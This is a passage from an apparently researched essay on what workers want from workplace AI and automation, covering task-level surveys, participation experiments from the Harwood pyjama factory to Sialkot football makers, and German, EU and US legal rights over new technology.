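More recent studies have tried to explain why people want to give up some tasks and keep others. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) took the anthropologist David Graeber's argument that many people privately think their jobs are pointless and tested it on tasks instead of whole jobs. In their survey, 202 American workers gave 620 ratings of 171 tasks. The survey measured how pointless a task felt with five statements, including that nothing important would change if the worker stopped doing it, and that it existed only to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances.

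The more pointless a task felt, the more workers wanted AI to do it. An increase of one standard deviation in pointlessness, roughly the difference between an average task and one that feels more pointless than five in six others, was associated with a 0.39-point increase in the desire for automation. Workers also thought such tasks needed less human involvement. The feeling varied within a single job. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but saw less meaning in recording patients' vital signs.

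A task can feel pointless to the person doing it and still matter to somebody else. Processing loan applications and preparing legal documents scored high on pointlessness, but they matter to the people waiting for the loan or the contract. Ghia and colleagues accept this, and conclude that firms should hand such tasks to AI if it can do them reliably, rather than drop them. The workers' low estimate of how much human involvement the tasks need deserves some suspicion, because people who find a task pointless may not be the best judges of how carefully it has to be done.

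In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a patent-based index to estimate which tasks AI could do or greatly speed up, and asked workers what those tasks meant to them. Workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI more with creativity, happiness and freedom. The less exposed tasks involved more personal contact and awareness of other people's emotions. These findings suggest that workers' wishes and technical progress may conflict, because they give reasons to doubt that AI will mostly take over pointless tasks.

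This fits the low correlation between desire and capability in WORKBank. It is not independent support for Ghia and colleagues, since the two studies share two researchers and evidently the same 202 workers and 171 tasks. Ranjit and colleagues also extended their results to 10,131 tasks by having language models answer as if they were workers. The models' answers matched real workers' answers reasonably well where the two could be compared. Still, it would be odd to base workers' influence over AI on an AI system's predictions of their answers.

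Ranjit and colleagues also asked 197 developers which traits they would give an AI system that helped with these tasks. The developers emphasised politeness, strictness and imagination, while workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical systems. In a claims office, the developers' program might courteously refuse an incomplete form, while the workers' might accept it and flag the missing postcode. Both groups wanted systems that adapt to the individual user. The developers were people on Prolific with technical jobs who used AI regularly, so their priorities may differ from those of the teams that design insurers' software. But a company could discover such a gap cheaply by asking its staff what they want before it buys a system.

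### When the system decides

WORKBank workers rated tasks they already had, but automation can also leave people with new ones, such as explaining a decision they didn't make. *From Tool to Agent* draws partly on interviews of about 90 minutes with 16 Americans who used AI at work, including six doctors, five people in banking and five in jobs where AI assigned work or made recommendations that staff were expected to follow. What they wanted from AI depended on who made the decision and who had to answer for it.

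The doctors used AI as an assistant and made the final decision themselves. They wanted to know when the AI was likely to be wrong, for example because of a poor scan. Experienced doctors wanted brief signals and trainees needed fuller explanations to learn from, but the software gave everyone the same information.

In the banks, software approved or refused loans, and the staff had to tell the customer. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. Another had seen the system approve a loan for one of two friends in very similar situations and refuse the other. He could only tell the one who was refused that he was sorry. These bankers needed reasons they could give customers and a way to correct the system when, for example, a customer had gone bankrupt because of medical bills.

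Where the AI acted as a manager, workers wanted to examine and challenge its pattern of decisions. A crew member at a chain wondered why the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar. A recruiting director's team usually started from the AI's recommendation. "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team," he said. Some workers also missed sorting out such problems by talking with managers and colleagues.

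Sixteen interviews can't show how common these experiences are, but they reveal a problem that a rating from 1 to 5 would miss. A loan officer might give 5 to automating the credit check, then be appalled to find that the new job is defending the results. The Human Agency Scale would miss this too, because it measures how much a person contributes to a task, not whether that person takes the blame. Two workers at H2 are in very different positions if only one of them can overrule the system. Workers can give a useful answer about automation only if they know whether they will have that power.

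### Who wants to slow automation down

Surveys about tasks don't settle what workers want from public policy, because a worker can welcome software in the office and still want the government to restrain it, or the reverse. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drew on a survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries and found them more optimistic about robots and AI than the usual story of workers against machines suggests. In surveys in the United States and Germany, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects.

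*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the workers in Spain most at risk from automation were the ones who wanted to slow it down. It measured risk by how routine each worker's occupation was and by how often the worker did tasks that are hard to automate. Workers also said whether they thought new technology at their workplace was good or bad, and which policies they supported. Most thought its effects were positive, and few wanted to slow it down.

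Workers at higher risk were more likely to take a negative view of technology, and workers with a negative view were more likely to want the government to slow it down. Yet measured risk did not itself predict support for slowing or stopping change, according to IFOW's *Technological risk and policy preferences*, a summary of the study. These findings are compatible because two weak correlations can combine into an even weaker one. Suppose the correlation between risk and a negative view is 0.2, and the correlation between a negative view and wanting to slow technology is also 0.2. If risk affects policy views only through negative views of technology, the correlation between risk and wanting to slow technology is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is close to zero.

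A government therefore can't assume that people in the occupations easiest to automate want protection. Many of them aren't worried, and some of the people who are worried have fairly safe jobs. An employer also can't treat a lack of protest as a sign that jobs are safe. The Spanish survey can't show whether people at high risk would object if they understood the risk.

Gallego and colleagues also found little evidence that worried workers wanted more generous compensation, such as unemployment support. These workers wanted change to slow down. An experiment in which some participants had to think about technology at work before giving their views on policy produced similar results. One reason may be that slower change lets people keep their jobs, identities and social surroundings, which a payment doesn't. Another may be that politicians rarely present redistribution as an answer to automation,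 so people don't think to ask for it. Either way, economists who would compensate workers harmed by automation rather than slow it down shouldn't assume that those workers would prefer this.

The Spanish results may not hold for today's AI. Kuo, Gallego and colleagues ran the survey in October and November 2018, when a question about new technology at work would have made people think of computers and robots rather than programs that write reports. A claims adjuster who felt safe in 2018 might now worry about automation.

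Better information might bring workers' views closer to their real risks. Arntz and colleagues gave randomly selected participants scientific findings about the likely effects of automation on jobs, which made them less worried. But the findings moved participants' policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed before. An employer who explains the evidence before asking staff what they want may get better-informed answers, but can't count on the explanation to win them over.

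## Experiments that gave workers a say

Surveys can record what workers want, but not what happens when an employer acts on it. Since the 1940s, researchers have studied this by giving some workers a say, withholding it from others and comparing the results. Such experiments are better evidence than workers' own accounts. The behavioural scientists Wu and Paluck cite meta-analyses in which participation had a correlation of 0.39 with workers' behaviour when studies relied only on self-reports, but only 0.12 when studies used several kinds of measurement.

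### Pyjamas in Virginia

The most famous of these experiments took place at a pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia, probably in the summer of 1947. Whenever managers changed a job, output fell and people quit. Coch and French (1948), in *Overcoming Resistance to Change*, tested whether workers would accept a change more readily if they helped plan it. Coch was the factory's personnel manager, and French was a psychologist who advised it. Both followed Kurt Lewin, a social psychologist who thought democratic groups were more efficient than autocratic ones.

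The experiment involved 46 workers whose jobs and piece rates (the pay for each finished item) were about to change. As was usual at the factory, managers called 18 pressers into the office, told them competition made the change necessary, and took questions. Thirteen folders heard a fuller explanation and chose representatives to help design the new job and set the new rate. In two smaller groups, of eight and seven workers, everyone took part.

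The pressers were hostile to their supervisor, held back production and filed grievances about the new rate. Three of the 18 quit within 40 days. *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research* (Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen, 2017) reports that output under full participation rose to about 15% above its earlier level. Groups with more say produced more and lost fewer members.

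However, the pressers were an unsuitable comparison group, because almost any other group would have looked cooperative beside them. Desmond and Wilson (2018), in *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change*, note that Lewin had already identified them as a close-knit group that held its output to 50 units a day and picked on a member who produced more. Working alone, that member produced as many as 92.

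The factory broke up the group of pressers after 32 days and scattered them. Two and a half months later, Coch and French brought 13 of them back together for a different pressing job and let all of them take part in planning it. This time the pressers quickly reached the efficiency that management wanted, so they can't simply have been difficult people. But the time apart may have ended their habit of restricting output, and the three who disliked the first change enough to quit were missing.

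The groups also differed in how the change was explained to them. The researchers showed the participating workers two garments and told them that the one made in 1946 had sold for twice as much as the one made in 1947. The pressers heard only a general remark about competition. The more vivid explanation might have won workers over without any participation. It was also doubtful, since Desmond and Wilson point out that US consumer prices rose 17% between June 1946 and March 1947, and that a union official could have used such figures to challenge the story.

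The workers had just joined a union, partly so that it would negotiate their piece rates. William Gomberg, a union official, later complained that nobody had told the union about the experiment. The company's president, Alfred Marrow, thought this improbable but confirmed that there had been no announcement. So the workers took part in setting a rate without the representatives they had chosen for that purpose. They could influence how the job changed, but management had already decided that it would change and that output should go up.

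Lewin had defended democracy at the factory because it was more efficient, not because workers were owed it. An employer who consults staff for that reason can stop when it no longer improves efficiency, and it doesn't always do so. French failed to reproduce a colleague's earlier results with group decisions at the same factory, which he blamed on his own inexperience as a democratic leader. Researchers kept the unions fully informed when they later repeated the pyjama experiment at other Harwood factories and in Norway, but these repetitions were less successful. In 1958, French led a reorganisation of the Marion plants that, according to Burnes (2019) in *The Role of Alfred J Marrow and the Harwood Manufacturing Corporation*, made the company more profitable. All 1,000 employees took part, so there was no group to compare them with.

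### Twenty minutes a week

Wu and Paluck ran a much better experiment in 2016, at the Chinese branch of a multinational clothing manufacturer. It covered all 65 of the factory's sewing groups, which had 1,752 workers, nearly all women. Every morning, supervisors talked to each group about the previous day's work and set goals for each worker. In 31 randomly chosen groups, once a week for six weeks, a research assistant spent 20 minutes encouraging the workers to discuss their work while the supervisor kept quiet. In the other 34 groups, an assistant took notes during the usual talk, so that both sets of workers knew somebody was watching them.

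The sewing workers were paid only by the piece, so their pay was a good measure of their output. Over the six weeks, workers in the participatory groups earned about 592 yuan ($88), or roughly 11%, more than the others. The gap was about as large in the six weeks after the meetings stopped, and it took nine weeks to fade. The researchers counted absent workers as producing nothing, so a difference in attendance could have looked like a difference in productivity. But normal working hours hardly differed between the participatory groups and the others, and output per hour was also higher in the participatory groups.

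The meetings also seem to have reduced quitting. In the 12 weeks after they ended, 15% of workers in the participatory groups quit, compared with 23% of the others. The researchers hadn't planned to study this and did so only when the data became available, but the difference is large. Workers in the participatory groups were also more satisfied with their jobs and felt more in control and more respected by the factory, though they weren't significantly happier.

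Wu and Paluck found no sign that the meetings worked because workers taught each other better ways to sew. A week after the meetings ended, workers who had attended reported knowing no more sewing techniques than the others and were no better informed about whom to call when a machine broke. Groups that spent more of their meetings solving problems didn't produce significantly more. The meetings also didn't seem to work by making workers aim higher.

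Talking was associated with higher output. When workers spent 25% more time speaking up about production, without solving any problem, their group produced about $58 more a week. Talk about other matters was associated with an extra $32. Output was higher where supervisors praised people for speaking and, during the experiment, lower where supervisors interrupted them. The researchers therefore attribute the higher output to the experience of having a voice.

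This explanation is plausible but far from proven. The trial is strong evidence that the meetings worked, but much weaker evidence about why. The researchers randomised the meetings, not the amount of talking, and a group that is already doing well may talk more. Some of the results that count against the other explanations were borderline. For instance, the link between problem-solving and output in the six weeks after the meetings narrowly missed statistical significance. If having a voice motivated people, one might also expect those who felt most empowered to have increased their output most, but the two weren't correlated.

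Before the experiment, the workers hadn't been interested in having more of a say. A manager who followed their wishes would not have held the meetings, and more of the workers would have quit. Their lack of interest may have been an adaptive preference, formed over lives spent near the bottom of a strict hierarchy, or they may have reasonably expected nothing to come of talking. That expectation would have been partly right, because the supervisors had to listen but nobody had to act on what they heard. The meetings gave workers less of a formal say than a proper consultation would have.

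### A better way to cut pentagons

Factories in Sialkot, Pakistan, make about 30 million footballs a year. The usual design has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2015), Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues describe a die they invented that fits more pentagons onto each sheet. The new die reduced the material cost of each pentagon by nearly 7% and a firm's total costs by about 1%, a worthwhile saving when the average profit margin is 8%.

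In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, expecting them to adopt it quickly. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. The most common reason the others gave was that their employees resisted it.

More than 90% of the firms paid a pure piece rate, so a cutter gained nothing by saving material. The new die slowed cutters while they learned to use it, and they had reason to fear it always would. Some told the owners the die was no good. By contrast, one large firm that paid its workers a monthly salary with a bonus bought 40 of the dies, having received none for free.

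To test whether pay was the obstacle, Atkin and colleagues ran a second experiment in September 2013 with the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They reminded 16 of them of its benefits. In the other 15, they also explained the problem with piece rates to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings each, if they could show the owner that they were able to use the new technique. (The printer's work had to change slightly as well.)

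| | Reminder only | Reminder and payment |
|---|---|---|
| Firms not yet using the die | 13 | 13 |
| Accepted the offer of payment | – | 8 |
| Adopted the die within six months | 0 | 5 |

If the offer had made no difference, the chance of all five adopters being in the paid group would have been about 2%. With so few firms, the size of the effect is still very uncertain. Besides compensating workers, the offer alerted the owner to the conflict of interest and let him watch somebody use the die successfully. Atkin and colleagues argue that the result can't be explained just by the owner's attention being drawn to the die, but a demonstration by his own cutter may well have persuaded him that it worked.

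Suppose a cutter earns $150 a month and the die slows him down by 10%. He loses $15 a month, while the typical firm saves $413. The die easily passes the compensation test, but under a fixed piece rate the owner gets the whole gain and the cutter loses money. A payment of $150 would cover ten months of that loss. If he were back to nearly full speed after three months, it would far exceed his total loss. The two payments together would cost the firm less than three weeks' savings.

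The cutters' resistance was therefore good evidence of their own interests but not of the die's value. An owner who believed what they told him would have rejected a useful tool. If he had instead taken their opposition as a sign that they stood to lose, he could have asked how much and promised to make it up, leaving them little reason to mislead him. Not all resistance is like this, and compensation didn't solve everything even in Sialkot, where five of the 13 firms turned down the offer and eight still weren't using the die after six months.

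The cutters had no formal say over the technology, but they helped keep it out of most of the firms for more than a year. Employers who don't consult their workers may therefore still face what is in effect a veto, and a particularly wasteful one, because workers who can't bargain openly over their losses have to hide their reasons for resisting.

### Votes on smaller matters

Some experiments have let workers vote, usually on questions much less important than whether to adopt a machine. In *No recognition without participation*, Savorelli, Ecchia and Orsini (2022) studied about 110 workers in three Italian care homes belonging to the same organisation. In one home, staff voted on how managers should recognise good work. They chose a private meeting in which the manager would congratulate those who had made the fewest mistakes that week. The second home introduced the same scheme without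 a vote, and the third had no scheme.

Staff who had the scheme imposed on them made about 50% more mistakes than staff in the home without one. Most of the extra mistakes concerned internal procedures rather than the care of residents. Where staff had voted, they made about as many mistakes as staff in the home with no scheme. The vote seems to have prevented harm, but having no scheme for congratulating staff would have worked equally well.

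Each arrangement was tried in only one home, so a bad month in the second home could look like an effect of the missing vote. The researchers accept that this wasn't a randomised trial, but point out that mistakes increased when the scheme began and fell after it ended, which makes a coincidence less likely. However, 76% of staff in the second home were native Italians, compared with 42% in the home that voted, and people in different homes may react differently to the same scheme.

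A trial in India compared workers' votes with managers' decisions at 125 small firms that weave carpets for Obeetee, the country's largest carpet maker. Every two weeks for 12 weeks, each firm gave out bonuses worth 10% of its average monthly earnings. The workers voted on who should win in some firms, the manager chose in others, and a public lottery decided in the rest. Altiorem's summary of the trial, *Power to the personnel?*, reports mixed results.

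Only about 48% of workers in the lottery firms were present on a typical day. Voting raised attendance by about 4 percentage points. Managers' choices didn't improve attendance, but they raised productivity by 6% compared with the lottery. They also made workers talk to each other less about work, and increased suspicion that the manager was rewarding favourites. Voting also led to a form of favouritism, because workers sold their votes for a share of the bonus.

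An employer could reasonably prefer either method, depending on whether absence or slow work was the bigger problem. The workers may have known who wove fastest but voted for someone who would share the money, so the trial doesn't show that workers are bad at judging performance. Workers voting on software could similarly support whichever plan paid the majority the most.

Before trying either method, 80% of managers and 59% of workers preferred voting. Managers who had chosen the winners became much less keen on voting, presumably because they had seen productivity rise. Workers tended to like whichever method they had experienced. This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much say they want, since many respondents have known only one arrangement.

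Laboratory experiments allow closer control. In *Ceding control*, Mellizo, Carpenter and Matthews (2017) randomly assigned participants to be managers or workers, and gave the workers a task that took real effort. Output was 7 to 12 percentage points higher when the workers voted on how to divide their pay than when the manager imposed a scheme. Savorelli and colleagues cite another laboratory study, in which participants did sums and some voted on whether to receive a fixed wage or a piece rate. That study found no effect from voting. Even consistent results would be hard to apply to a claims office, because laboratory participants don't risk losing their livelihoods.

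### The missing experiment

No published trial appears to have randomly given some workers a say in whether their own tasks are automated. In the trials that have given workers a say, other people still made the most important decisions.

| Experiment | What workers could influence | What others decided |
|---|---|---|
| Coch and French | The design of the new job and its piece rate | Whether the job should change |
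| Wu and Paluck | What the group discussed | Whether to act on it |
| Atkin and colleagues | Nothing formally | Whether to use the new die |
| Savorelli and colleagues | The form of the recognition scheme | Whether to have one |
| Indian carpet trial | Who won a bonus | How large the bonus was |
| Mellizo and colleagues | The pay scheme | What the task was |

People may welcome a say in how they do a job they will keep, but react quite differently to a say in how they lose it. If an insurer has already decided to close an office, inviting the adjusters to vote on how to run the farewell meeting would probably insult them. The care-home study suggests that a vote on details can make a harmless scheme acceptable, but it doesn't show whether a vote would do the same for a change that takes away people's income.

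Workers also have less reason to cooperate when they don't expect to stay. Brahm, Lafortune and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance*, tested cooperation on safety in 12,761 small and medium-sized Chilean firms. They sent some managers a letter about teamwork, with pamphlets to share with workers on the firm's main dangers and how to avoid them. The accident rate fell by 15% compared with firms that received nothing. Workers gained no formal power, so this is evidence for cooperation rather than for a right to be heard. The effect appeared only in firms with low turnover and was strongest where there were few competitors. Software that threatens jobs would therefore make cooperation harder, because people would expect to work together for less time and because firms often buy it under pressure from competitors.

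The same problem affects what workers are willing to share. A seamstress in the Chinese factory could explain a trick to her colleagues without risking her job, but an adjuster who explains to a software developer how she spots a false claim may be helping to replace herself. The Sialkot cutters misled their employers to avoid what was probably a small and mostly temporary loss of pay, so adjusters who face dismissal have a much stronger motive to keep quiet.

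Workers displaced by a machine would also need much more compensation. The new die used slightly more labour, so the cutters kept their jobs, and a month's earnings was enough to change some of their minds. If a machine instead replaced a cutter earning $150 a month, and the best job he could find paid $100, the same payment would cover only three months of his loss. The Sialkot trial shows that paying the losers can overcome resistance, but its figures can't be used to estimate what displaced workers would accept.

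The way these experiments measure success would also be misleading, because they mostly track the output of people still at work. If an office replaced six of its ten adjusters, the remaining four might be more productive and more satisfied than before, and the change would look like a success in a study of only those four. A proper trial would also have to track the people who left, including what they earned and how they were doing a year or two later.

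An insurer with 60 similar claims offices could run a trial. It could tell staff at 20 offices about its new software, consult staff at another 20 before deciding, and install it in the last 20 only if staff representatives agreed. Researchers could then compare which tasks each group of offices automated, how long customers waited, how many mistakes the offices made and what happened to everyone who worked there at the start. Nobody seems to have run such a trial, perhaps because it needs an employer willing to leave the software out of offices that refuse it.

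Testing when to consult workers would be easier. The insurer could consult half its offices before choosing the software and the other half afterwards, and keep the final decision in both cases. This would show whether early consultation leads to better software and fewer lost jobs. It would provide little evidence about a veto, and neither design could show what happens when competing insurers automate without consulting anyone.

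## Legal rights over new technology at work

An insurer running such a trial in Germany couldn't assign its offices freely, because German law requires it to consult staff representatives about new technology and, for much office software, to get their agreement. In the United States, the same insurer could install the software without asking anyone unless its adjusters had a union.

### Consent to monitoring in Germany

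Germany's Works Constitution Act sets out the powers of works councils, which staff can elect in workplaces with at least five permanent employees. The strongest power over technology is in section 87, which gives the council codetermination (a joint say with the employer) over installing or using equipment meant to monitor staff behavior or performance.

The courts read this broadly. A device falls under section 87 if it can monitor staff, whether or not the employer means to use it that way, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the industry association Bitkom. Claims software that logs who opened which file, and when, would normally qualify, and the insurer would then need the council's consent before switching it on.

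If the council refuses, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, which the employer pays for. Suppose the insurer and the council each appoint three members. The two sides must then agree on an independent chair, or a labour court appoints one. The six members vote first without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the dispute again and hold a second vote, in which the chair takes part. The committee might allow the software but bar managers from seeing figures for individual adjusters. Its decision replaces an agreement between the two sides, so the council can't block the software by refusing alone.

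Section 87 requires the council's consent for software that can monitor staff, even if they like it and it eliminates no jobs. A program that reads invoices and records nothing about staff could eliminate ten posts without needing consent under this rule. This gap matters less in practice because most office software keeps logs. A council worried about jobs can use its consent to the logs as leverage, but if the talks fail, the committee will rule only on the monitoring.

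Employers can also avoid the rule by having no access to the data a tool collects. In a case before the Hamburg Labour Court, an employer published guidelines that allowed staff to use ChatGPT in a web browser, through private accounts they paid for themselves. Littler's *Germany does works council have say when employees use ChatGPT* reports that the group's works council asked the employer to block it. Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* reports that the court decided in January 2024 that the council had no right of codetermination. The employer couldn't see what anyone typed, so it couldn't use the tool to monitor them. The ruling is a sensible reading of a rule about surveillance, but it left the council with no codetermination over a tool that could change everyone's work.

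### Consultation, experts and retraining

Even where the council can't refuse a new technology, it usually has a right to be consulted. Under section 90, an employer planning new working procedures, including the use of AI, must inform the council and hand over the necessary documents. It must also discuss the effects on people's work early enough for the council's objections to influence the plan. Gehrmann and colleagues say the employer has to explain how the tool works and what it will change, but doesn't have to write new documents for the council. If the vendor has told the employer very little, the council may not learn much either. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) warns that dependence on proprietary systems can limit what employers and workers' representatives can inspect.

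An expert can help with this. Councils normally have to show that they need outside advice, but the Act treats that advice as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI. The insurer therefore can't refuse on the grounds that the council already knows enough or should ask the IT department. The two sides still have to agree on the expert, the scope of the work and the cost. If the insurer refuses to agree, the council can ask a labour court to override the refusal.

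The council may also propose alternatives to job cuts, such as shorter hours or different working methods. The employer must discuss them and, in workplaces with more than 100 employees, explain in writing why it finds them inadequate. This resembles Hsieh's proposal that managers should have to give workers reasons, but here no tribunal can overturn a bad reason.

However, if the software changes the adjusters' work so much that their skills no longer suffice, the council has codetermination over their training, and the conciliation committee can impose a programme. The insurer may then have to train the adjusters for the new work even if it would rather hire people who can already do it.

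Most of these rights belong to the council, but individual workers have a few of their own. An adjuster can require her employer to tell her how planned technology will affect her job and, if she will need new skills, to discuss how she could learn them. She can also put a subject on the council's agenda if 5% of the staff support her. With that support, three intake clerks whom the council had neglected in favour of the adjusters who elected it could at least make it discuss their problem.

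### Job cuts and social plans

Suppose the insurer wants to replace 30 of the 200 people in a claims office. A company with more than 20 employees must inform and consult the council about changes that could seriously disadvantage a large part of the staff. These include closing or shrinking important departments and introducing entirely new working methods. The two sides then try to agree on a reconciliation of interests, which covers whether, when and how the change happens, and a social plan, which covers compensation for the people it harms.

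If the council and the employer can't agree on the change itself, the conciliation committee can only mediate, and the employer may eventually go ahead. If they can't agree on the social plan, the committee can impose one. A council therefore can't forbid the insurer to automate the work, but it can delay the change and make it more expensive.

For example, suppose the social plan pays 40,000 euros to each of the 30 people, or 1.2 million euros in total. If the software saves 1.5 million euros a year, the insurer recovers that amount in under ten months. If the software saves only 100,000 euros a year, recovery takes 12 years, and the insurer will probably keep the staff. The social plan therefore has some of the effect of a charge on displacement. It also pays the losers, which the compensation test doesn't require, but it need not cover their full losses. The committee must avoid an unreasonable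 burden on the company, and it must exclude anyone who turns down a reasonable job elsewhere in the company.

There are other exceptions. If the change consists only of job cuts, the committee can impose a plan only if dismissals reach a threshold, which is 37 in an office of 200. The insurer's 30 dismissals would fall short, but this exception probably wouldn't apply if the software also introduced an entirely new way of working. Companies less than four years old are exempt from imposed plans unless they were formed in a restructuring, so a new insurer could cut its claims staff without a cost that its older rivals have to pay.

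An employer that doesn't try to reach an agreement before making the change may owe compensation to the people it dismisses. Regional labour courts disagree about whether a council can also get an order stopping the change while talks continue, so the council's power to delay it depends partly on where the office is.

The council has another chance to slow things down when the dismissals begin. The employer must consult it about every one, and a dismissal without consultation is void. The council can object if, for instance, the adjuster could stay on after reasonable retraining. If it objects and she sues, she can usually insist on keeping her job until the case is over. The council can't call a strike, because the Act bans industrial action between councils and employers.

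### The dispute over German reform

Germany's employers' confederation, the BDA, complained in September 2026 that slow codetermination was delaying the introduction of new equipment and that works councils could in effect block urgent restructuring, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Mitbestimmung im Betrieb*. The BDA wants deadlines for negotiations, after which employers could decide alone. It also wants employers to be able to act provisionally in urgent cases, without waiting for the council or the conciliation committee.

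Delay can be costly, and a council can use it to extract concessions unrelated to the software. But an insurer that knows it can decide alone after eight weeks has little reason to offer anything in week seven. Provisional use raises a similar problem if the insurer retrains its staff and cancels its old software before the committee meets, because the committee would then find it hard to order a return to the old software. A deadline for the committee's decision would reduce delay without letting either side gain by stalling.

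*KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), from the German trade union confederation DGB, proposes turning works councils' rights to information about job design and staff planning into enforceable codetermination rights. Companies would have to involve the councils before buying an AI system and assess its effects on jobs, health and training. Councils could also compel employers to negotiate a general agreement on how to introduce AI, which at present requires both sides' consent. The proposal would involve workers while the choices are still open, although employers would reasonably ask how many purchases the procedure would cover. The DGB's answer is a traffic-light system that reserves the closest scrutiny for the riskiest applications.

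The two confederations have since agreed on a joint position on the economic opportunities of AI, but not on codetermination, as *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports.

Most German workers have no council to exercise these rights. The employer-friendly German Economic Institute found that only 7% of workplaces had one and that councils represented a third of private-sector employees, down from half in 1996. Even where unions are active, staff may have little influence. The union ver.di surveyed more than 13,000 people in information and communications technology, and only 5% said they had substantial influence over how their workplace introduced AI.

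### European rules on AI and platform work

EU law sets minimum rights for workers in countries whose own laws give them less. Under the 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees, medium-sized and large employers must consult staff representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. This duty covers automation with or without AI. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects workers' rights to information, consultation and collective bargaining, but Marciniak points out that it doesn't make every private business decision grounds for a Charter claim.

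The AI Act will also require employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* lists the uses in employment that count as high-risk, including recruitment, performance evaluation, task allocation, monitoring, promotion and termination. The requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for these systems shortly before that date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, both give the new date as 2 December 2027.

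Even then, the duty will mostly concern AI that manages people. An insurer will have to tell its adjusters if it uses software to assign them claims based on their past behaviour. The duty generally won't apply if the software settles pet claims without an adjuster, because it is then making decisions about vet bills rather than workers. The people most likely to lose their jobs could therefore be told nothing under the AI Act and have to rely on older laws about consultation and redundancy. Member states can pass rules that protect workers better, and the DGB wants Germany to do so by strengthening codetermination.

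The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for people who find work through apps, such as couriers. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It requires platforms to explain their automated monitoring and decision systems, and to consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems or changing them substantially. Platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must cover the reasonable cost of an expert for the representatives. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can demand an explanation and a review. If these rules had applied when Deliveroo introduced Frank, the Italian riders could have challenged how the system treated strikes and illness before it ranked anyone, though the directive wouldn't have required Deliveroo to get their agreement.

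Platform workers may also find it hard to form the bodies that exercise such rights. In January 2026, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that people who work mainly through an app can elect a separate council for their area only if the area counts as an establishment or an independent part of one, according to a press release quoted by the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut (2026). A company that replaces local managers with an app could make it harder for its couriers to elect a local council.

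Outside platform work, the EU has no general law on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and assess workers. The European Parliament asked the Commission in December 2025 to propose one, and the Commission planned a Quality Jobs Act for late 2026. Parliament and the member states would have to agree to any proposal, and it would probably not take effect until years later.

### Decisions and effects in American law

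American workers have no general right to negotiate over technology without a union, and only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to one. Larger employers must usually give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but they don't have to discuss alternatives. A company without a union can't easily set up a German-style works council, because federal law bans labour organisations that the employer dominates.

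Where there is a union, its influence depends largely on whether the employer must bargain over the decision to adopt new technology or only over the effects. An insurer that must bargain over the decision to use claims software has to negotiate before committing itself, and the union can propose different terms for keeping the adjusters. If the insurer must bargain only over the effects, it can adopt the software regardless, and the talks cover severance pay, retraining and who leaves first. Neither duty requires the employer to agree, and after a genuine deadlock over the decision, it can normally go ahead.

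In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained before replacing the maintenance workers at its California plant with a contractor's employees to save money. The Court reasoned that the same work continued in the same plant under similar conditions, and it upheld an order to restore the jobs with back pay. But Justice Potter Stewart, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that employers shouldn't have to bargain over decisions at the core of running a business, such as investing in labour-saving machinery.

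*First National Maintenance*, the 1981 case about the Brooklyn nursing home, narrowed the duty to bargain. When a decision is mainly about the scope of the business but eliminates jobs, the employer must bargain over it only if the benefit to labour relations and collective bargaining outweighs the burden on the business. The company and the nursing home were in a dispute over the company's fee, and the union could have done little about it. The Court did not decide whether employers must bargain over automation, and unions and employers can each find support in the two rulings.

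AI makes the question harder because it can resemble either a machine or a contractor. An insurer that spends three years and 50 million dollars building its own claims system has made the sort of investment Stewart had in mind. An insurer that pays a vendor for each claim the vendor's AI agents settle has invested almost nothing. The same work continues, but an outside supplier does it for less, much as in *Fibreboard*. The employer could answer that the 1964 case involved replacing people with other people. That difference matters if the rule is meant to stop employers from escaping a union's wages by hiring cheaper workers, but it matters less if the rule is meant to give the union a chance to solve the employer's problem, since adjusters can offer to work differently or for less whether people or software would replace them.

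Unions have begun to use the resemblance between automation and contracting out in their contracts. A bargaining guide by the Canadian Union of Public Employees recommends clauses against contracting out to stop employers from handing members' work to AI. But American unions sometimes weaken their position by signing broad management-rights clauses that leave decisions about equipment to the employer.

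### Widening the right to bargain

The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026 with the Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, a union federation, and two other groups, argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and need unions to act on that knowledge. It notes that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against displacement, and urges Congress to strengthen bargaining through bills such as the PRO Act.

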